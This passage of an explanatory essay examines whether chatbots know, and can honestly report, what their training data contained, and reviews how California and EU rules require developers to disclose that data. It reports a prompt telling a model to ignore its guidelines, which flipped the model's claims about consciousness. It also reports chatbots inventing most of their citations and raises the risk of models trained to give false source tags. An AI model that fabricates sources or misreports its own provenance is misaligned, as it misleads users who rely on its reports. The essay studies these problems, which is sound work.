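None of these tests establishes whether the fact was in the training corpus. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could check because they used OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo 3 models, which also has a public corpus. They tested versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and sorted the results into four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
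|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | The model memorised the fact | The model never learned the fact, lost it, or can't produce it |
| Not in the corpus | The model worked the answer out or guessed | The model lacks the fact, as expected |

A right answer with no known training document behind it (the bottom left combination) makes most sense in subjects such as mathematics. The largest model solved 87.6% of new problems from one set of school maths questions, close to the 90.1% it solved from the part of the set it had trained on, so it can evidently work out answers it has not seen. Nobody can work out the year a charity started, so a right answer to that question suggests a lucky guess, a clue in the question, or a training document that the researchers missed.

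For the "seen" questions, Ye and colleagues took passages from web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers in the corpus and had another model write a four-option question about each one. They counted how often each entity's name appeared in the whole corpus and compared frequent entities with those that appeared only once. Each OLMo model answered every question 11 times.

| Model size | Frequent entities: right answers | Entities seen once: right answers | Entities seen once: average probe score for the right option | Entities seen once: second probe picks the right option |
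|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% |

The paper's summary presents the gap between 84% and 54% as evidence that models hold rare facts internally but fail to express them. Both figures come from the smallest model, but they measure different things. The 54% is the share of questions the model answered correctly, while the 84% is the average score a probe gave to the right options. A probe that gave every option 0.84, right or wrong, would produce the same figure. The second probe gives a fairer comparison because it chose among the same four options as the model. By that measure, the gap is 22 percentage points for the smallest model and 11 for the largest.

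Part of the gap seems to come from the format. When the researchers put five example questions in the prompt, the smallest model's accuracy on entities seen once rose from 53.6% to 63.3%, although the examples were about other subjects. The largest model did not improve.

Some of the entities counted as "seen once" may have appeared more often, because the search matched only exact names and would have missed mentions like "the Bills" and "the team". That might help explain why the models did so well on them, when the small models in other experiments needed hundreds of exposures to learn an invented fact.

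### How the unseen questions were chosen

For the "unseen" questions, Ye and colleagues used news quizzes from the RealTime QA collection and Wikipedia articles on current events, restricted to events after OLMo 2's release. All three models answered each question 11 times without answer options, and the researchers discarded any question that a model got right even once. They did this to remove questions that older text could answer, but it means that the main results for unseen content come from questions the models had always failed.

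Ye and colleagues report results without the filter in an appendix. The largest model got 80.2% of seen web questions right. On current events it got 43.8% with the filter and 60.5% without, so the filter nearly doubles the apparent drop. On the news quizzes it got 43.6% with the filter and 41.8% without. They do not explain this increase, which is odd because removing questions that models could answer should lower the score.

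The unfiltered results also cast doubt on the probes. For the smallest model, the first probe's average score on current events was 80.8%, about the same as on seen content. The second probe picked the right option for 67.1% of these questions, where guessing would score 25%. Older text may have contained some of the answers. But if a probe does this well on events after the model's release, its success on entities seen once may also come partly from clues in the questions rather than facts in the weights.

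### Self-checking on seen and unseen content

Ye and colleagues also had the models judge whether their own answers were correct. In their summary, they report 83% accuracy on trained content and only 49% on unseen content, no better than chance. These figures match the largest model's results on academic questions and on filtered news quizzes, respectively, with the model reasoning step by step first on the quizzes. Without that reasoning, it scored 53 to 55% on the filtered unseen questions. Without the filter, it scored 64 to 67%.

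The smallest model showed the reverse pattern, scoring 28 to 34% on seen content and 61 to 66% on filtered unseen content. It may have replied "incorrect" to nearly everything, which is usually wrong on seen content and right on unseen content. That is more plausible than a model judging its answers better on subjects it had never come across.

The same problem affects the largest model's results. It got 83.0% of the academic questions right, so it could have scored 83.0% on self-checking by replying "correct" every time. The table compares its actual scores with the best it could have done by always giving the same reply. This assumes that the self-check covered the same mix of right and wrong answers as the accuracy figures:

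| Questions (32-billion model, no step-by-step reasoning) | Right answers | Best score from a fixed reply | Actual self-check score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| Seen, web | 80.2% | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| Entities seen once | 68.2% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Unseen news quizzes, filtered | 43.6% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
| Unseen current events, filtered | 43.8% | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| Unseen news quizzes, unfiltered | 41.8% | 58.2% | 66.9% |
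| Unseen current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 60.5% | 64.3% |

On seen content, self-checking did hardly better than replying "correct" every time. It clearly beat a fixed reply only on the unfiltered unseen questions, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The fall from 83% to 49% is therefore poor evidence that models can judge their answers on familiar content but not on unfamiliar content. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance between right and wrong answers.

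### Can the model use what a probe finds?

Suppose a probe gives "The Tarnbeck Reading Trust started in 1998" a high score and the same statement with any other year a low one. The model might still never answer 1998, because the probe is a separately trained classifier and may combine information in a way that the model does not when it answers.

Tan and colleagues trained one probe on the internal state of Qwen2.5 7B to predict whether that model's own answers were right, and another on the internal state of the smaller Qwen2.5 3B as it processed the same answers. On a test where all the errors were self-consistent, the two probes did almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.813. A probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. Qwen2.5 7B cannot have used information from inside another model, so a probe's ability to recognise a right answer does not show that the model being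 tested used the same information.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the model's internal state and seeing whether its output changes too, as Ferrando and colleagues did when they strengthened Gemma's features for known and unknown names. They can also look for conditions in which the model states the fact itself, such as when it reasons before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded.

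A tester should therefore let the chatbot reason before concluding that it doesn't know the trust's starting year. But reasoning can also lead to an educated guess, which is why Calderon and colleagues did not allow it when they tested what a model had encoded. The tester should also let the chatbot reason when asking about the invented charities.

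## Can a model say where its knowledge came from?

Suppose the chatbot passes every test so far. It answers 1998 however the user words the question, and it declines to give a starting year for the invented charities. The user then asks how it knows, and it replies that it learned the date from the trust's website and the local newspaper. This reply is a source report, a model's own statement of where an answer came from.

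Passing the tests is evidence that the model knows the date, but a correct date is very weak evidence of which sites the model learned it from.

### Two conditions for a self-report

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence that it is true. She takes both from philosophers' work on how people refer to themselves and learn from each other's testimony.

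The reference condition requires the statement to be about the model that produces it. In the philosopher John Perry's example, a shopper with a torn sack of sugar can know that somebody's sack is making a mess without realising "I am making a mess".

Under the causation condition, the thing reported has to play a part in producing the report, so the report would have been different if the facts had been different. If a woman looks out of the window and says that it is raining, her remark is evidence of rain, but a recording of it played on a later day is not evidence of that day's weather, even if she was right when she made it.

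Šekrst applies these conditions to models' claims about whether they are conscious, and she traced where the wording of those claims comes from. She used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with published training data and saved copies from many points in training. The models she tested were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows how often some phrases occur per billion tokens in four bodies of text:

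| Phrase | The Pile (Pythia's pretraining corpus) | Dolma (close to OLMo 2's pretraining corpus) | Example dialogues for OLMo 2's post-training | Pairs of better and worse answers for OLMo 2's post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

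OLMo 2 picked up the standard denial of feelings mostly after pretraining, when it was trained on example dialogues. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of only 0.13% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues raised it to 24.6%. Šekrst had expected the model to learn the denial during pretraining, because Dolma includes some chatbot transcripts.

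The finished assistant's claims also depended heavily on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with details such as walks by the river and birdsong.

Šekrst concludes that neither a model's claims to be conscious nor its denials can be used as evidence about whether it is. She argues only that nobody has shown that these models meet the causation condition, and does not claim to have shown that they fail it. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their internal states.

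### From consciousness to the corpus

A developer can check a model's claims about its training corpus, unlike claims about consciousness, for which nobody has an answer key. For example, the developer could search its files for the Tarnbeck Reading Trust and mark the chatbot's answer right or wrong. If a model's statements about its corpus were usually right, we could come to trust them without understanding how the model produced them.

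Without such a record, the causation condition is still useful, but we have to apply it to specific claims, because the corpus as a whole helped to cause every output of the model, including its mistakes. For the claim "I learned this from the local newspaper", the test is whether the chatbot would still name the newspaper if the developer retrained the same model without the newspaper's articles. If it would, the claim is not evidence that the articles were in the corpus.

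A model's answer about the starting year could pass a test of this kind, since models trained on anonymised text lost most of their factual recall. There is much less reason to expect its reports about sources to pass, because the training text does not usually include a page's address.

The reference condition applies less clearly here. In "my training data", "my" presumably refers to the model, and Šekrst does not dispute this for finished assistants. But the rest of the model's claim may describe chatbots in general. For example, "My training data included Wikipedia, books and public websites" would be roughly right for almost any model, so it is hardly evidence about this one.

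In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 model configurations from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its behaviour, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

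The larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. This result concerns behaviour, so it may not apply to training data. A user can still adapt the method by asking the chatbot what a typical model's training data would contain about the trust, and asking another company's chatbot the original question. If all the answers are similar, the chatbot's original answer probably reflects what chatbots and charities are generally like.

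A user can also test whether the answer follows the prompt. OLMo 2's finished assistant denied having an inner life in 58.8% of its answers to plain questions, and in 92% when the prompt first stated that it had none. Similarly, a user could tell the chatbot that its training data contained no local newspapers, then ask where it learned about the trust. If it now names only the website, its answer probably depends more on the prompt than on the training data. An unchanged answer doesn't show much either, because it could be a stock reply.

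The same caution applies when a chatbot replies that it doesn't have access to its training data, as many do. That reply is correct when the model answers from its weights alone, but it isn't evidence that the model has inspected itself. The phrase "I don't have access" is about seven times as common in OLMo 2's example dialogues as in Dolma. The counts don't show what the phrase referred to, and in many cases it was probably something other than training data, such as live information.

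Šekrst points out that models' statements about themselves are excellent evidence of the text that produced them. This does not help someone who wants to know whether a model is conscious, but it is useful here because we want to learn about the text. If a model keeps producing "as an AI language model", its training data very probably contained the phrase many times. Similarly, if a model reliably answers "1998", we can infer that its training data included a page that conveyed the date. Neither inference requires us to believe the model's description of its training.

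### Recalling everything about one person

To know whether coverage of the trust was "mostly favourable", a model would need some grasp of all the documents about it. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* They invented diarists, gave each one between one and eight diary entries, and trained models on every entry as a separate document. Each entry had a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", followed by one to eight short lines such as "Time: Morning". The models then had to recall all of a diarist's entries in order.

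The training data included the question and full answer for 90% of the diarists, so that the models could learn the task. The researchers used half of the remaining diarists to choose when to stop training and the other half for the final test. The models had trained on the entries of these remaining diarists, but never on a list of those entries. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and every word was right.

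The models came from three older families (OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5) and had between 7 million and about 3 billion parameters. Small models typically recalled what looked like a random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models more often stopped at the right number, particularly when trained on more diarists. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters got 91.9% of the test questions exactly right. A Pythia model with 70 million got 21.6%, and the smallest Flan-T5, with about 80 million, got 13.1%. Flan-T5 models began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only with the two largest sets of diarists.

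So a model can learn how much it has been taught about someone, at least in unusually favourable conditions. Every diary entry carried the diarist's name and a number. When the researchers supplied the second entry, OPT and Pythia models continued with the third and fourth, so part of the skill may be continuing a numbered series and learning where it ends. But pages about the Tarnbeck Reading Trust are not numbered, and many call it "the charity".

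The models also had lower recall when information was scattered across documents, as information about a real organisation nearly always is. Every model did better when all of a diarist's entries were in a single document, and the Flan-T5 models became almost perfect.

The largest experiment had 64,000 diarists and nearly 300,000 short documents. Even the small nanochat models had a corpus of 97 million documents, most of them presumably much longer. Prato and colleagues also trained the models on the diaries repeatedly until the models had memorised them. This made the models overfit to this one task, and the researchers did not check whether the models could still do anything else. They write that a proper test would put the documents into the pretraining corpus of a much larger model and teach the recall task during post-training, which they did not have the resources to do.

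To teach a chatbot this skill, a developer would also need correct answers to train it on. For each example organisation, the developer would have to find every page in the corpus that mentions it.

### "The document" or "my own knowledge"

Models may be better at a simpler kind of source report. If a chatbot has a document in front of it, a user can ask whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models produce these reports. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question about a well-known fact. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it was wrong. The usual results looked like this:

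| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | the document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | the document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | own knowledge |

When the user asks about the source, a model could produce these reports by checking the document again or by using information stored while it answered the first question. As a model processes a conversation, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token at each layer. Later tokens draw on this store, called the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again.

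The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. In one experiment, they removed the stored numbers for the document or replaced them with those for a different document. For instance, a model that had answered "Tokyo" now had a sentence about Canada in its cache. The source reports stayed the same in all four models, although the models could quote the new document when asked.

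In another experiment, researchers left the document alone and replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in two runs, first after the sentence about Paris and then after the sentence about snow. When the second run's numbers replace those in the first, the document is still the sentence about Paris, but the model now reports that the answer came from its own knowledge. Every eligible report changed in this way, in all four models. Using numbers from a run with the same type of document changed none of the reports.

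The researchers kept only eligible runs, meaning those in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected source report before any editing. These made up 92 to 100% of runs in most conditions, and 81 to 82% for one model with irrelevant documents. The 100% result is therefore evidence about what the reports depend on, not about how often they are correct.

These results partly meet the causation condition, since the reports depend on a state the model was in while it answered. Šekrst requires evidence that changing an internal state changes the report, and also requires researchers to identify that state by something other than the reports. Afendulev and colleagues did something close to this with the two smaller models. Before asking any question about sources, they calculated the average difference in the stored values between runs with supporting documents and runs with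 irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting that difference, at a sufficient strength, reversed at least 98.9% of reports. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

What the state represents is less clear. In the first row of the table, the model reports that "Paris" came from the document, but it would have answered "Paris" without one. The stored state might record that the document supported the answer, that the model used the document, or a mixture of the two. Some evidence links it to use. When the researchers applied the same change while the model was answering, the answer often switched, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Changes towards the model's own knowledge switched the answer in 51 to 71% of cases, and changes towards the document did so in 73 to 85%.

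None of this helps a model say which training page it learned something from, because the cache belongs to one conversation. A model also computes keys and values for each page during training, but the software discards them after updating the weights. If a chatbot with web search says it took the trust's starting year from the charity register, its report may well depend on how it produced the answer. With search off, the most it could report on this basis is that the answer came from its own knowledge. If it adds that it learned the year from the local newspaper, that claim needs some other explanation.

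Even within a conversation, models can lose track of sources. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied it, the models always recognised their own words. When asked only after a whole series of pairs, and not told whether they were right, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, or about 57% overall, where guessing would get 50%. The models, from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, are no longer among the best, and newer ones may do better.

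### Invented citations

Users often ask for a more specific source than "my own knowledge", such as a title or a link. Without web search, a model generates these the same way it generates any other text. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots invented 86% and up to 91.4% of the references they gave. Current models probably invent a much smaller share, since *Predictable Confabulations* found that larger models recall more real references.

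A real reference may not be where the model learned the fact. The chatbot might cite a genuine newspaper article that gives the trust's starting year but was never in its corpus, because it learned the title from a list of links on another site. Or the article might have been in the corpus, but the model learned the date mainly from somewhere else. Checking that a citation exists and supports the answer is useful to someone who wants to know about the trust, but it doesn't establish that the model learned the fact from that source.

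Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions about known documents and asked it to name its sources without searching. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23% of its citations were to articles that supported what it had written. On questions based on ordinary web pages and scientific papers, the figure was zero, even though its answers about the papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy. (GPT-4.1 also did the marking.)

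The zero for web pages is not entirely fair. Many web pages have no usable title, so the researchers had another model write one, which GPT-4.1 could not have known. Wikipedia titles are easy to guess because an article is usually named after its subject. A model asked for its source on a famous charity can guess that Wikipedia has an article under the charity's name. The same guess would produce a false citation for the Tarnbeck Reading Trust, which is too small to have an article.

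### Putting labels on the training documents

These failures result partly from how developers train models. If the training text included a label for each source, a model could learn the labels along with the facts. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) were the first to try this for a model's own knowledge, in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*.

Researchers created 100,000 documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier. They tested it on the other half.

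Putting the identifier once at the start or end of each document worked poorly. The researchers suggest that the model connected the identifier with the document as a whole, while the test questions were about single facts. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. Even this result required extra copies of each document with the sentences reordered. The software also restricted the model to identifiers that existed, so it could cite the wrong document but not an invented one.

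Each fact in this artificial setting appeared in only one document, so there was a single right source to name. A real organisation's starting year may appear in several documents.

Huang and colleagues used a corpus closer to real text: 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and recently written fictional documents, with document titles as the labels. They compared two methods. The simpler one added the title to the end of each passage. In the other, called active indexing, a second model wrote many additional questions and answers. Some asked what a named document contained, and others gave facts from several documents and cited the right titles.

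The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Questions based on | Titles added to passages | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The largest gain, on scientific papers, was 30.2 percentage points. For papers and fictional documents, a citation counted only if it matched the one document the question came from, so the scores may miss other documents that also supported the answer. Still, about two thirds of the citations were wrong even with the better method, and the model could again choose only from real titles. Larger models generally did better. The best result in any of the four categories was about 41%, from a 14-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

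The model did more than pick titles that resembled the question. In a separate experiment on the fictional documents alone, with more of the additional text, 46.7% of its citations were correct. For documents whose titles were a poor clue to their content, about 40% were still correct.

Active indexing needed 2.75 billion tokens of additional text, about seven times the size of Huang and colleagues' original corpus. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 has 5.9 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many as that corpus. At the same seven-to-one ratio, a developer would have to generate more than 40 trillion additional tokens. The developer might not need to label everything, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources such as Wikipedia. That would be of little use for a small charity, which is covered mostly in other sources.

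Titles would also be a problem, because many organisations, including the trust, have a page called "Our history". Huang and colleagues had to rename documents to give each a unique title. A user given one of these new titles would need the developer's list to find the page.

Citing a document that contains a fact is also different from reporting where the model learned it. Qwen2.5 had very probably processed many of the Wikipedia articles before the researchers added labels. If it had first learned a fact from an unlabelled web page and later learned to connect that fact with a Wikipedia title, it would cite Wikipedia. The citation could be correct and useful without showing how the model first learned the fact.

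### Tags for whole datasets

Labelling whole datasets is easier than labelling documents. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this so that developers could find out which part of the training data had caused a bad answer. Two models with 8 billion parameters were trained further on five datasets, each with its own tag, including medical conversations, questions about fictional authors and examples of harmful requests. The models learned to add the right tag after an answer when the prompt began with a special marker.

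On new questions, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. They could have remembered where they learned the material, but a simpler explanation is that they worked out the tag from the text. A question about a rash, for example, probably belongs to the medical dataset. Mo and colleagues compared the models with a separate 1-billion-parameter model trained only to sort answers by dataset, which was right about 98% of the time.

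The researchers also ran tests in which sorting by topic should be harder. When they gave each of the 199 fictional authors a tag, the tagged models beat all the separate methods of matching answers to sources and reached 100% on reworded questions that combined facts from different parts of the training data. However, all those questions came from one dataset about fictional authors, so the model only had to recognise that a question was about one of them.

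Another test used questions that drew on two sources. The models scored more than 99%, but the scoring was generous. An answer counted as a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among ten sampled outputs, apparently with no penalty for extra, wrong tags.

Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. Common Crawl alone covers tens of millions of domains. A developer could use a single tag for all of Common Crawl, but that tag would be almost useless to someone trying to find out where a chatbot's information on the trust came from. The method also has to be part of training, so adding it to a finished model requires further training. And someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make invented information look well sourced.

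These three studies show that a model can learn to name sources if a developer trains it to. They give no reason to believe source reports from chatbots without that training. If a developer announces this feature, it is worth asking what the labels refer to, how much of the corpus has them, and how often the model gives the right one for obscure subjects.

### The document that Claude recited

A model has revealed part of its training data in at least one well-known case. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a long document about Anthropic's aims in late 2025. Anthropic staff then confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained the model on it.

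This shows that a model's output can reveal a training document. It is weaker evidence against the argument about source reports, because Claude needed only to have memorised much of the document's wording to recite it, and did not need any record of when or how Anthropic had used it.

Even before the confirmation, the recital could have been fairly strong evidence. A model can give the same wrong year every time, but it is much less likely to repeat several pages of invented text in nearly the same words across many separate conversations.

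But consistency would not have shown where the text came from. Developers often place hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, and a model can repeat those without having trained on them. The text might also have been a public document by someone outside Anthropic. If Claude had added that Anthropic used the document in training, that would have been another source report, with the same weakness as Bard's claim about Gmail.

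The confirmation ruled out these alternatives because it came from people who knew what Anthropic had done without relying on Claude's output. It did not show that every sentence Claude recited was accurate. A model can memorise most of a document and fill the gaps with plausible wording, and finding the filled-in parts requires comparing its output with the original.

We also can't tell from one confirmed case how often such recitals are genuine. People are more likely to hear about a recital that turns out to be real than about the many "internal documents" that chatbots may have invented. To estimate the rate, someone would have to collect recitals before knowing which were genuine and then check them all.

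The case is also a poor guide to what a chatbot could reveal about a small charity. A developer has good reason to train a model thoroughly on a document about its own aims, but no reason to do the same with the Tarnbeck Reading Trust's history page. If a chatbot reproduced that page with search off, a user could compare the text with the trust's website without the developer's help. A close match over several paragraphs would be good evidence that the corpus contained the page or a copy of it.

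## What do developers disclose about their training data?

Anthropic's staff could confirm that Claude's recital was genuine because they knew what the company had trained it on. The Tarnbeck Reading Trust has no contacts at Anthropic or OpenAI, so it depends on what developers publish. Developers disclose their training data at roughly three levels of detail: a general summary of the kinds of data, a list of the web domains (such as example.com) that supplied text, and a corpus that anyone can search.

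| Disclosure | What the trust could learn about its own website | What it could learn about other people's pages on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | Nothing | Nothing |
| List of domains | That the developer used something from the site, if the site is on the list | That the developer used something from the local newspaper's site, but not which articles |
| Searchable corpus | Which of its pages are in the corpus | Which pages are in the corpus, if they name the trust in a way that a search can match |

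### California's general summaries

Since 1 January 2026, the California law AB 2013 has required developers to describe the training data of their generative AI systems on their websites. The duty, set out in *Civil Code section 3111*, applies to systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay for them. It also covers companies that fine-tune models (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). The law sets no penalties of its own, but the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

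The law specifies twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* deals with them in about 250 words, which cover all of the company's systems at once:

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Publicly available data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers |
| What the data does for the system | Helps it "better understand human language and the world" |
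| Kinds of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Copyright and public domain | Copyright may protect some of the data, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Mentions partners, but not the terms |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
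| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| When collection took place | From about 2018, and it continues |
| When the developer first used the data | 2021 |
| Synthetic data (material that AI generated) | Yes |

OpenAI's summary touches on every topic but names no dataset or website. OpenAI could have published the same text whether or not it had trained on the trust's history page, so the text is not evidence either way. Even a short summary could have helped. If OpenAI had answered the first question with the name and version of a public dataset, the trust could have searched that dataset for its own pages.

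Other developers have been about as general. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers the law's topics under separate headings, but describes the sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" in their first statements and left out details that companies consider competitively sensitive.

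### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block the state's AI training data law, three days before it took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets is an unconstitutional taking of its property.

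On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that he rejected the property argument because xAI had made only general allegations and had not proved that it had unique datasets, specific dataset sizes or proprietary processes that would lose their value if disclosed.

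xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, Popular AI reports. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. Until then, the duty to publish still applies.

California told the appeals court that the law makes developers disclose factual information that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state's lawyers also stressed that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. These arguments may well save the law, but after saying that it requires so little, the state may find it harder to argue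 later that 250 words are too few.

### The EU's threshold for naming domains

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission provides and explains the required form in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, but it need not cover pages that a chatbot only retrieves when it answers a question.

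The form requires far more information than California's law does. Developers must list the top 10% of domain names, by amount of content, from which their own crawlers collected training data. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

A developer that took text from a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them if it were a large company, but only 1,000 if it were a small one. The trust's website, with perhaps twenty short pages, would almost certainly be left off the list, because newspapers, universities and online shops have thousands of pages each. Its absence would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the developer had used it.

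Even a large website might not have to appear on the list. Developers report ready-made public datasets such as Common Crawl as whole datasets, in a different part of the form. If a developer got the trust's history page from Common Crawl and not from its own crawler, it would not have to list the trust's domain.

Some organisations would also be hard to identify in the list. The form asks for the top-level and second-level domain, as in "example.com", so a charity that uses a free website builder might appear only under the builder's name. If a developer followed the form literally, a British charity with an address ending in .org.uk would appear as "org.uk", although a sensible developer would presumably list the full registered domain.

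For a small organisation, the most useful part of the notice covers domains that are not on the list. The European Commission recommends that, on request, developers tell people with a legitimate interest whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain. The trust could ask about its own website, but developers don't have to answer. It is less clear that the trust could ask about the local newspaper's articles, because the recommendation concerns content that rightsholders have put online and the trust does not own the articles.

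The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the summaries, would not find out for the trust either, because the notice rules out checks on whether a developer used specific content.

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the form for accepting broad ranges instead of the precise figures on dataset size and composition that the organisation had proposed. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one had used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

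### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and more informative than OpenAI's California statement. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names Common Crawl as a source, GPTBot as its crawler, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated synthetic training data. It says it may also train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings.

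The trust can check its website's logs for visits from GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. A visit would show that OpenAI had fetched a page, but not that the page had been kept after filtering. The trust can also add an instruction to its site telling GPTBot to stay away. OpenAI says it designed the crawler to respect such instructions and that it takes steps to apply them to public datasets too. If the trust had blocked GPTBot from the start, its own pages would be less likely to be in the corpus, though copies on other sites could still be there.

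The form then asks for the most relevant domain names. OpenAI's answer names no domains and lists only kinds of site, including technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-hosting services, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". Millions of websites, including the trust's, might count as general-interest sites.

The dates in OpenAI's two disclosures are also hard to reconcile. In the EU summary, OpenAI gives the period of its crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but in the California statement it reports that it started collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it cannot have started crawling in 2013. Some of the data may have come from an older collection, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

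Other developers have filled in the form in much the same way. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawls. Most named Common Crawl but did not say which version they used, so outsiders could not look up which pages came from it. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers.

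By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. AIAL also grades the summaries:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
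| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades mostly went to small developers that release their models openly. The summaries for the chatbots most people use are much less helpful.

### Enforcement since August 2026

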